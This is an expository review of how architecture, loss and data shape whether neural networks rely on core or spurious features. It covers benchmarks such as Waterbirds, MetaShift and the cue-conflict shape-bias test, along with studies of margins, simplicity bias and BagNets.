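# Inductive biases that make models rely on task-relevant rather than spurious features

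## Shortcuts, inductive biases and how reliance on the wrong feature is measured

Most sets of training examples allow a model to get the answers right in more than one way. A network trained to name birds from photographs may rely on the shape of the beak and feet, or on the background, since ducks are usually on water and woodpeckers are not. Both rules do well on photographs like those in training, but only the first still works when a duck is on a lawn. Some researchers study whether a model's design can steer it toward the right features. Much of this work concerns models whose workings people can inspect, in the hope that such models will also rely on the right features.

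The usual test case is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it from CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images, but in the test images each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. The counts below come from Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, who also used a harsher version in which bird and background always match during training.

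| Group | Training images, 95% version | Training images, 100% version | Test images | A rule that reads only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,694 | 2,255 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | 2,255 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | 642 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,101 | 642 | right |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, labelling an image "waterbird" if it shows water and "landbird" otherwise. It gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the 95% training set right, which is 95.0%. It would score about the same on new data with the same mix, so this accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. On the test images it scores exactly 50%, and it gets every image wrong in the two groups where the bird and background don't match.

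Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured 97.3% average accuracy, with groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A core feature is relevant to the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change, as beak shape does when the task is to identify waterbirds. A spurious feature, such as water in the background, predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature and does well on data like the training data. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a correlation between the label and an input feature as spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended.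 The correlation may exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds, or it may come from data collection, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

Which feature is core therefore depends on the task. Petryk and colleagues showed this by keeping the training images of the 100% version and changing only the validation and test labels, so that the task was to name the background and the bird became the spurious feature. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 72.9% worst-group accuracy on the background task, against 34.3% on the bird task. The training images supported both rules equally, but the background was easier for the network to learn.

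A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, describe an image *x* by its core features and an attribute *a*, such as the background, and split the probability of a label *y* into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{core} \mid y)}{P(\text{core})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, \text{core})}{P(a \mid \text{core})} \cdot P(y)$$

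The middle factor is the source of the problem. It is easy to calculate for Waterbirds if we ignore the bird's own features. In the training set, 95.0% of waterbirds have water behind them, compared with 25.9% of all birds, so the factor is about 3.7. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, and a water background raises the probability that the bird is a waterbird to 85%. In the test set the factor is 1, so a water background gives no information about the class.

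Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from three other kinds of shift, in which some attributes are rare in training, some classes are rare, or some attributes are missing altogether. They classify Waterbirds as a mix of spurious correlation, rare attributes and rare classes. A method that only handles rare classes well could therefore raise its Waterbirds score without making the model rely less on backgrounds. They compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that the methods improved robustness to some types of shift but not others.

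### Where an inductive bias comes from

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. In the 100% version of Waterbirds, the background always matches the bird type, so a model can fit the labels using either one, and its inductive bias determines which it uses.

Part of a model's inductive bias comes from the architecture, which determines what the network can compute. For example, a network whose units receive input only from small patches cannot recognise a whole shoreline. Part comes from the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to minimise. The rest comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network step by step, and from how long it runs.

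Sagawa and colleagues' experiments show how much the objective and the optimiser can do while the architecture and the images stay fixed. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Their alternative, group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst. Run to convergence, both fitted all the training images, yet they scored 60.0% and 76.9% on the worst test group. That is an inductive bias in the strict sense. A strong penalty on large weights then raised group DRO to 84.6% and dropped ordinary training to 21.3%. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave 86.0% and 6.7%. (These last networks no longer fitted the training images perfectly, so they also differ in which errors they accept.)

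However, Group DRO needs to know which group each training image belongs to, so part of its gain comes from extra labels. The same may also be true of any constraint that comes with its own annotations. Pretraining is another confounder, because nearly all the image networks in these experiments start from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Readable by design and explained afterwards

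A model is interpretable by design if some part of its computation that a person can read determines the output. The clearest example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of named attributes, such as wing colour, and then chooses the class from that list. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) defines it as a model whose predicted class depends on the image only through the predicted concepts. Another example is AIM, in which the network learns masks that switch off parts of its feature maps before the final decision. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) argue in *AIM* that whatever the masks leave visible directly causes the classification.

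Some explanation methods are applied after a model has been trained. A heatmap estimates which pixels mattered for an answer, and a probe is a small extra classifier that tries to recover a concept from the network's internal activity. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), probes on an ordinary bird network recovered the attributes with an average error of 0.09, compared with 0.03 for attributes read directly from a bottleneck. More importantly, a person can change an attribute in the bottleneck and watch the answer change, whereas a probe may detect "red wing" in a network that doesn't use it.

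Even when a model is designed with a restricted layer, information that the layer's readable content does not express can still pass through it to the output. This problem is called leakage.

### Three possible links between readability and robustness

The constraint may block the route by which spurious information reaches the output. This gain is direct because nobody has to inspect the model and act on what they find. A mask that removes the background is the obvious example, but predicting a bird's attributes first, and its species from those, can also help. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so in training that attribute appears against many backgrounds, even if each species has a background of its own. The background therefore predicts the attribute less well than it predicts the species. *Concept Bottleneck Models* makes this argument and adds that an arbitrary set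 of concepts should not be expected to help. To show a direct gain, a study needs to compare two models with the same data, pretraining and labels, one with the constraint and one without, and test them under a shift without editing either model first. It also needs to test more than one kind of shift, because in the experiments of *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), concept bottlenecks changed where the model was sensitive to changes in the image but did not consistently make it more robust to them.

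Alternatively, the constraint may leave the shortcut in place but make it visible, so that someone can remove it. The gain then comes from the repair. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), two kinds of concept model trained on Waterbirds both relied on background concepts, even though the models were readable. Retraining them with only bird concepts raised worst-group performance by 6 to 13 percentage points.

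Comparing a model before and after a repair is not quite enough to show that readability helped, because a person who already knows that backgrounds are the problem can repair an opaque network too. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, roughly marked the birds in 287 images, used those marks to train a second network to find birds, and used that network to paste birds onto random backgrounds. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the result reached about 92% on the worst group, compared with 33.4% without the swapping, although the original training data had no images in which bird and background disagreed. Readability deserves credit only if it reveals a shortcut that people did not know about or makes the repair easier.

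The remaining possibility is that readability and robustness share a cause, most likely regularisation, meaning any pressure toward simpler solutions. A penalty that leaves a network with few active connections may make it easier to read and also give it less capacity to learn a shortcut, in which case readability would be a by-product. An experiment could test this by applying the same pressure to a model that stays unreadable and checking whether robustness still improves. The result can't be assumed, because the weight penalty that helped group DRO seriously harmed ordinary training.

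### The tests

**Worst-group accuracy** is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the model does worst. In Waterbirds, this is usually waterbirds on land. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on the 95% version, Sagawa and colleagues report 60.0%, Alshami and colleagues 71.1%, Petryk and colleagues 73.1%, and Roder and Schweighofer 74.9%. Petryk and colleagues' method gained 3.5 points over their own baseline, far less than the 14.9-point spread between papers, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

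A low score also does not prove reliance on the background. Roder and Schweighofer tested two models on the task without training them on it: CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which was told to ignore the background. Their worst-group scores were 31.5% and 70.6%, respectively. Petryk and colleagues, who also found CLIP weak on this task, suggest that the categories "landbird" and "waterbird" were too rare in its training data. A high score can depend on which species are in the minority group. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in that group, worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most of the methods compared.

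**TravelingBirds**, from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps all 200 species. Each species gets a randomly chosen type of place in training and a different one in testing, so robins might appear against the sky and then on grassy plains. The learned link between species and place is therefore misleading throughout the test set, whereas half of the test images in Waterbirds have a helpful background. Plain accuracy is the usual score for TravelingBirds. In Alshami and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer image network, fell from 87.9% on the original bird photographs to 59.5% on TravelingBirds.

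**MetaShift** (Liang and Zou, 2022) uses natural photographs rather than composites. It sorts the images of an existing collection by what else appears in them, which gives 12,868 sets such as "cat with sink". In one test, a model is trained on cats with sofas and beds and on dogs in some other setting, then tested on dogs with shelves. As the dog photographs in training changed from cabinets and beds to boats and surfboards, the accuracy of ordinary training fell from 84.4% to 24.0%. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the model had learned to associate furniture with cats. In a second test, cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors, with exceptions making up 12%, 6% or 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy fell from 71.5% with 12% exceptions to 56.2% with 1%.

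Later papers use different selections of images under the name MetaShift. *HSFM* (2026) tests on 201 cats and 259 dogs, all with shelves. The labels are also unreliable. *SwordBench* (2026) left MetaShift out after finding images that lacked the animal or object in the label.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced the **ImageNet-9 Backgrounds Challenge**, which has nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and several altered copies of each image. The background gap (BG-GAP) is a model's accuracy when each object is placed on a background from another image of its own class, minus its accuracy when the background comes from a random class. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained only on images of the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points.

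The pretrained network scored 96.2% on the unaltered images, and most of the drop from there to random backgrounds already appears when the new background comes from the right class. Pasting itself therefore seems to lower accuracy, and the background gap excludes that effect. The gap should always be reported with the accuracy, because a model that guesses at random has a gap of zero.

**The energy pointing game** (EPG) looks at where the evidence lies instead of whether the answer is right. It takes a heatmap and an outline of the object, and divides the heat inside the outline by the heat in the whole image:

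$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\text{heat on the object}}{\text{heat on the whole image}}$$

An evenly spread heatmap gets an EPG score equal to the share of the picture the object fills. The older pointing game checks only whether the hottest point falls on the object. Both metrics depend on an explanation made after training, even when the model is designed to be interpretable, and neither reliably tracks robustness. In one of Alshami and colleagues' settings, masking raised worst-group accuracy on the 95% version of Waterbirds from 81.6% to 90.7%, while the EPG score fell from 68.3% to 63.0%. Similarly, in Petryk and colleagues' results on the 100% version, a network with a built-in attention map placed its hottest point on the bird in 26% of images, compared with 46% for the ordinary network. Yet its average worst-group accuracy was 7 points higher, a gap about as large as the variation between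 runs.

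## How networks come to prefer one predictive feature over another

When bird and background always match, as in the 100% version of Waterbirds, more images of the same kind would not help a network choose between them. This is the selection problem, and it limits what any architecture can achieve:

1. When two rules agree on every training example, only the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns.
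2. Two tasks with different core features can have identical training images and labels, as naming the bird and naming the background do in that dataset.
3. Given identical training data, a learner arrives at the same rule for both tasks, apart from random variation between runs.
4. A rule that relies on the core feature in one task relies on the spurious feature in the other.

An architecture can therefore favour only features of some kind, such as large, local or simple ones, rather than core features in general. This preference helps when the core features are of that kind.

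Some biases are still better than others in practice. People care about some tasks much more than others, and if the core features in those tasks are mostly of one kind, an architecture that favours that kind will usually do well. The argument also assumes that the learner gets only images and labels. An outline of the bird, or a list of its attributes, adds information about which task is meant.

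### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two properties to explain which features a network relies on. Predictivity is how often a feature, taken alone, gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input and use it. The paper defines a shortcut as a feature that is more available than the core feature but less predictive.

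They built artificial data in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a core value $z_c$ and a shortcut value $z_s$. Both values follow a bell curve whose centre lies a distance μ from zero, on the side given by the label, and the predictivity ρ is the probability that the value has the same sign as the label:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_i,\, 1), \qquad \rho_i = P\big(y = \text{sign}(z_i)\big)$$

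A predictivity of 0.90 requires μ = 1.28, and 0.85 requires μ = 1.04. To make the input *x*, a list of 100 numbers, they multiplied each value by an amplification factor α, placed it along its own random direction *w*, and added the results:

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts. Passing a feature through random nonlinear layers makes it less available, since a network then has to undo them.

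A model should rely on the shortcut to some extent in these data, because the shortcut adds a little information to the core feature. The two features had predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, and the researchers set the correlation between their values at 0.6. Under these conditions, the statistically best rule gives the core value about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut value. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best rule's reliance on it. They measured reliance by checking whether the model's answers followed the shortcut or the core feature at 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two values.

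When both features were equally predictive, the networks favored the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. In one example, the shortcut bias reached 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Deeper networks had a larger bias when the shortcut was amplified 64 times as strongly as the core feature. Linear models stayed close to the best rule, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. This held for two common activation functions, which units apply to their inputs: tanh (an S-shaped curve) and ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero).

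A mathematical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer agrees with this. Linear networks of this kind have no bias toward available features. ReLU networks are more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

$$\alpha_s\,\mu_s > \alpha_c\,\mu_c$$

A shortcut with predictivity 0.85 would thus outweigh a core feature with predictivity 0.90 once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation uses several approximations, and the difference between the two features appears only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the derivation is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

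In images, the area a feature covers has a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour carried the shortcut and a square whose colour carried the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when its availability was four times that of the square, even when the circle was less predictive. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or taking the colour out of the background all raised accuracy on images where the background didn't match the bird.

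### Why a large margin favours the shortcut

Linear models can still rely on shortcuts, though. In the artificial data above, the two classes overlap, so no linear model can classify every training example correctly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a case that should be easier, in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly. They found that ordinary training still produced a linear model that relied mostly on the shortcut.

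Training can favor one predictive feature over another because of how the loss depends on the margin, which is the label (+1 or −1) times the model's output. A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger one means the model is more confident. The usual training loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero. If a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

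A small example shows why this solution can favour the shortcut. Suppose a model has three inputs: a shortcut with a large value, a core feature with a small value, and an accidental detail that marks particular training examples. The table multiplies each input by the label, so a positive number means the input agrees with the label.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Core feature | Accidental detail | Margin with weights (0, 1, 0) | Margin with weights (0.1, 0, 0.1) |
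|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 typical examples | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 typical example with a detail | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 exception, where the shortcut is wrong | −10 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |

The weights (0, 1, 0) use only the core feature, and their squares sum to 1. The weights (0.1, 0, 0.1) instead use the shortcut for the typical examples and the accidental detail for the exception, and their squares sum to only 0.02. Both solutions classify every training example correctly with a smallest margin of 1, but the second can use much smaller weights because the shortcut's values are so large. The exact max-margin solution is very close to the second, at about (0.098, 0.020, 0.098). It misclassifies a new exception that lacks the accidental detail, with a margin of −0.96.

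Without the accidental detail, the model could handle the exception only by giving the core feature enough weight to overrule the shortcut, and the max-margin solution would then use the core feature alone. In real data, noise spread over many inputs can serve as this detail. A vector of 400 independent noise values, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a length of about 20 and is nearly orthogonal to other such vectors, so a model can recognise individual training examples by their noise without disturbing its answers on the others.

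Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs, 298 of which were pure noise. The shortcut was ten times as large as the core feature and matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterization cannot explain the failure. They also proved that the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise inputs.

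Puli and colleagues propose training for uniform margins instead, meaning the same margin on every example. In the table, the two kinds of typical example differ only in the accidental detail, so equal margins force its weight to zero. With that detail ignored, the typical examples and the exception differ only in the shortcut, so its weight must also be zero, which leaves only the core feature. Puli and colleagues proved the same result for their linear task whenever there are more examples than inputs.

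One way to encourage uniform margins is to penalize the square of the model's output, so that very confident answers raise the loss. The table below gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and for training with this penalty, averaged over two runs. CelebA contains celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour, and CivilComments contains online comments in which mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

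| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, settings chosen with group labels | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Output penalty, settings chosen with group labels | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary, settings chosen without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Output penalty, settings chosen without group labels | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

The gains of 7 to 13 points come from changing only the loss, not the architecture. The proof does not cover these networks, which have more parameters than training examples and so can reach uniform margins in many ways. The method also needs training examples in which the shortcut fails. If the last row of the small example were missing, a model could give every example the same margin using the shortcut, the core feature or any mixture of them, and the loss would not determine which it used.

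### Simplicity bias

In the experiments on amplification and margins, the two features were equally simple and differed only in size. A feature can also be more available because the rule that uses it is simpler. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from among those that fit the data. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is one of the standard explanations of why large networks generalise instead of memorising their training examples. It becomes a problem when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature.

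Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use the example of telling white swans from bears. A simple rule based on colour works for everything except polar bears, while shape works almost perfectly but needs a more complicated rule. They define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature is simple if a single cut separates the two classes, whereas a feature whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four pieces.

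In one experiment, networks classified images that joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. The networks used only the digit. Shuffling the digits between test images reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made essentially no difference. Training several networks and combining their answers did not help, nor did training on images altered to cause mistakes. On artificial data, networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature even when every complex feature was more predictive.

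Networks may fail to learn the complex feature later because, once the simple feature fits the training set, the loss is small and gives only a weak signal to improve. According to the analysis in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a network can even lose the traces of other features it had at the start. The bias is not absolute, however, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that do use the photograph in the joined images.

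Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, points out that researchers have defined "simple" in many other ways. Simple features may be those that vary slowly across the input, that smaller models can learn, or that a linear classifier can read from an untrained network. These definitions probably agree in most cases, but they don't have to. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), the simple features are a few low-frequency components of the image, meaning broad, smooth variations. Networks learned from these even though the many components carrying fine detail predicted the label better.

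#### Where the bias comes from

Many researchers attributed simplicity bias to gradient descent. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested this by giving networks random weights, without training them, and measuring the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how quickly the output varied as the input changed. Nearly all the random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

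Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer, pushed networks toward simple functions. Multiplying internal signals with one another, as attention does, pushed networks toward complex functions. Width had no effect. So much of the bias is present before training and depends on the choice of components. These results do not explain why depth increased shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, since depth did not make random ReLU networks simpler.

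#### How the amount of data changes the choice

The feature a network uses can also change as the training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, which takes *L* bits, and the corrections for what the rule fails to predict, which take an extra *D* bits per example. For *N* examples the total is

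$$\text{description length} = L + N \cdot D$$

A shortcut has a small *L* and, if it sometimes fails, a larger *D*. The core feature becomes the better choice when the training set is larger than

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}$$

For instance, if the core rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.2 bits per example, the switch to the core rule comes at 10,000 examples. If the shortcut never fails in training, the core rule saves no bits per example, and no amount of data brings about a switch.

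More training data can also make a network rely on a spurious feature, if that feature is more complex than the core feature but predicts the training labels better. The network learns such a feature only when the training set is large enough for the better predictions to outweigh the added complexity. Marty and colleagues tested both simple and complex shortcuts with coloured digits, using colour as the simple shortcut and a collection of small watermark patterns as the complex one. Reliance on the digit's shape rose as the training set grew, and in the watermark case it later fell again. Across their settings, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched between features had a correlation of 0.976, although real networks switched gradually rather than all at once. The test used only variations on one artificial task, in which the researchers controlled how complex and how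 predictive each feature was.

### Learned activation functions

If simplicity bias comes partly from ReLUs, replacing them should change which feature a network uses. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to design the activation function. They represented it as a curve of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the curve to lower the error on separate validation data. Repeating this with different starting weights and data gave an activation function they could reuse in new networks.

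The procedure barely improved ordinary image classification. Starting from a ReLU, it arrived at a function close to the GELU, a widely used smooth version of the ReLU. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as spreadsheets, learned functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, which often do better on such data. They also helped when a network had to predict a number rather than a category. More complex functions generally brought the improvement, though simple ones worked best on some of the tabular datasets.

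The researchers also tested shortcut learning with images that combine MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Both parts predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied on the digits and scored no better than chance (10%) when only the photographs were informative. The researchers then learned one activation function to favor the digits and another to favor the photographs. Each made the network rely more on the intended part, using the same training images and labels.

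This illustrates the selection argument, since opposite tasks called for opposite biases. But the right bias could not be determined from the training images. Learning the activation function for photographs required validation data in which the digits were uninformative, so someone had already decided which feature was core. The effect was also incomplete, as accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on data where only the photographs were informative. With long enough training, the networks went back to relying mainly on simple features.

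In a follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether one set of biases could suit every task performed by a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They replaced its main nonlinear functions with learned curves, froze the curves and trained new models from scratch, both on the task they had designed the curves for and on other tasks. The gains on small algorithmic tasks were large, with training on four-digit addition, for example, two to three times as fast. Most of these designs did not transfer to other algorithmic tasks, and many did worse on them than a standard transformer.

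The gains on English text and computer code were small, mostly below one percentage point of accuracy on children's stories, but the designs transferred well between datasets. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good compromise for language, while no single design was best for the algorithmic tasks. The models were tiny compared with current language models, and more data might erase the differences. The study measured speed and accuracy, not reliance on spurious features. It therefore supports the general point about biases and tasks but doesn't show that a learned curve would make a language model more robust.

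### Comparing architectures on the same shortcut

Paren compared transformers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The features were strings of bits, and the label depended on whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions was odd or even. Longer strings made a feature less available, and random errors in the labels made it less predictive. Transformers handled label errors better than MLPs did, but handled long strings worse.

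In one test, Paren combined five short features, each of which predicted the label correctly 60% of the time, with one feature that always did. MLPs and transformers trained on 8,000 examples both fitted about 99.9% of the training set. Yet when the short features had four or six bits, neither architecture reliably learned to use the perfect feature if it was ten bits or longer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used a different learning rate and regularisation.

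Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted the same visual shortcut in the training data of three architectures. They added a white 4 × 4 pixel square to every image, at a position that depended on the class, so a model could ignore the object and find the square instead. The architectures were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers. CNNs apply the same small filters across the whole image, while vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine them. The images came from MNIST, CIFAR-10, and datasets of clothing and house numbers.

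When a white square revealed the class in every training image, vision transformers, MLPs and CNNs were almost perfect on test images with the square and much worse on images without it. The drop was largest for vision transformers and smallest for CNNs on all four datasets. Longer training and a higher learning rate, which is the size of the steps in training, both made the drop larger. In Puli and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, however, a run with a higher learning rate and a stronger penalty on large weights had worst-group accuracy 20 points higher than a run with lower values of both. The results may differ because CelebA, unlike the white-square data, contains training images that are exceptions to the shortcut.

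The ranking of architectures may also depend on the kind of shortcut. The white square looked the same in every class, and only its position indicated the class. MLPs have separate weights for each position, and vision transformers normally receive an explicit code for each patch's position. A CNN's filters respond to the square the same way wherever it is, so CNNs probably have less access to its position. A shortcut based on texture, which small filters detect easily, could produce a different ranking.

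## Texture, shape and how much of the image a unit can see

A texture is a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or brick, while an object's shape is the arrangement of its contours. A network can recognise fur from a small patch, but to recognise the outline of a cat it has to combine information from distant parts of the image. A unit can only combine information from within its receptive field, the region of the image that can influence it. Texture can be relevant to the task, as elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in a photograph, but a sketch lacks that texture, and noise or rain can hide it.

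### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks classify images by shape or texture when the two conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, they made 1,280 such images covering 16 classes. They used only photographs and textures that all four of their ImageNet-trained networks classified correctly. Ten people took the same test. They saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, with no instruction to favour either cue.

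The score is called shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape} + \text{answers matching the texture}}$$

Answers that match neither cue don't count. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes, still showed a substantial shape bias.

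The result became the standard evidence that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias to the training images, not the architecture. They built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It also did fairly well on the original photographs, with a top-five accuracy of 82.6%, whereas one trained on the original photographs had a top-five accuracy of only 16.4% on the stylised images.

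### BagNets

A model can classify photographs well without using global shape. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed this with BagNets, which are ResNet-50s modified to have a small receptive field. BagNets replace most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so each top-level unit receives input from a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the 224-pixel-wide image.

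A BagNet turns each patch into a list of 2,048 features *f*, multiplies them by a set of weights $w_c$ for each class *c*, and averages the results over all *n* patches:

$$\text{evidence for class } c = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_c \cdot f(\text{patch}_i)$$

BagNets add up the evidence from each image patch, so a person can see exactly how much each patch contributed to the answer. They are interpretable by design only in how they combine this evidence. A deep network that is hard to interpret still computes each patch's features.

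The same sum prevents the model from using the arrangement of the patches. An image of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the model cannot detect whether a frame connects them. The table shows how much this matters, giving the percentage of images in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments for which the right class was among the top five guesses.

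| Model | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained and tested on stylised images |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

BagNets are the clearest example of an interpretable design that pushes a model towards local cues. If shape is the core feature, this constraint makes the model worse at using it. The constraint also doesn't block spurious backgrounds, because every patch of water can add evidence for "waterbird".

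The constraint does offer a way to find shortcuts. When Brendel and Bethge looked up the patches with the most evidence for each class, they found that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The models also identified book jackets by their text, and so mistook a miniskirt photograph with prominent lettering for a book jacket. Researchers could use such findings to repair the training images and so improve the models, but the study did not try this.

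BagNets also help show which parts of an image less interpretable networks use. Hiding the 100 small squares that a 17-pixel BagNet relied on most reduced a ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.26. Hiding the squares chosen by the best of four explanation methods, all of which had full access to the ResNet-50, reduced it only to 0.38. The two networks evidently use many of the same parts of an image. But the deeper networks resembled BagNets less than the older VGG-16 did, because their response to one part of an image depended more on the rest of the image.

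### Removing a cue instead of setting it against another

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict test:

- The "textures" contain more than texture. They keep the colours of the original image and parts of its contours, so a network that follows them may be using local shape.
- Style transfer paints the texture over the background as well as the object. A network that adds up evidence across the image therefore gets much more of the texture cue than of the shape cue.
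- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

A network can prefer a cue without relying on it. When two cues conflict, the network can follow one because it is more conspicuous, even if it would perform well without that cue.

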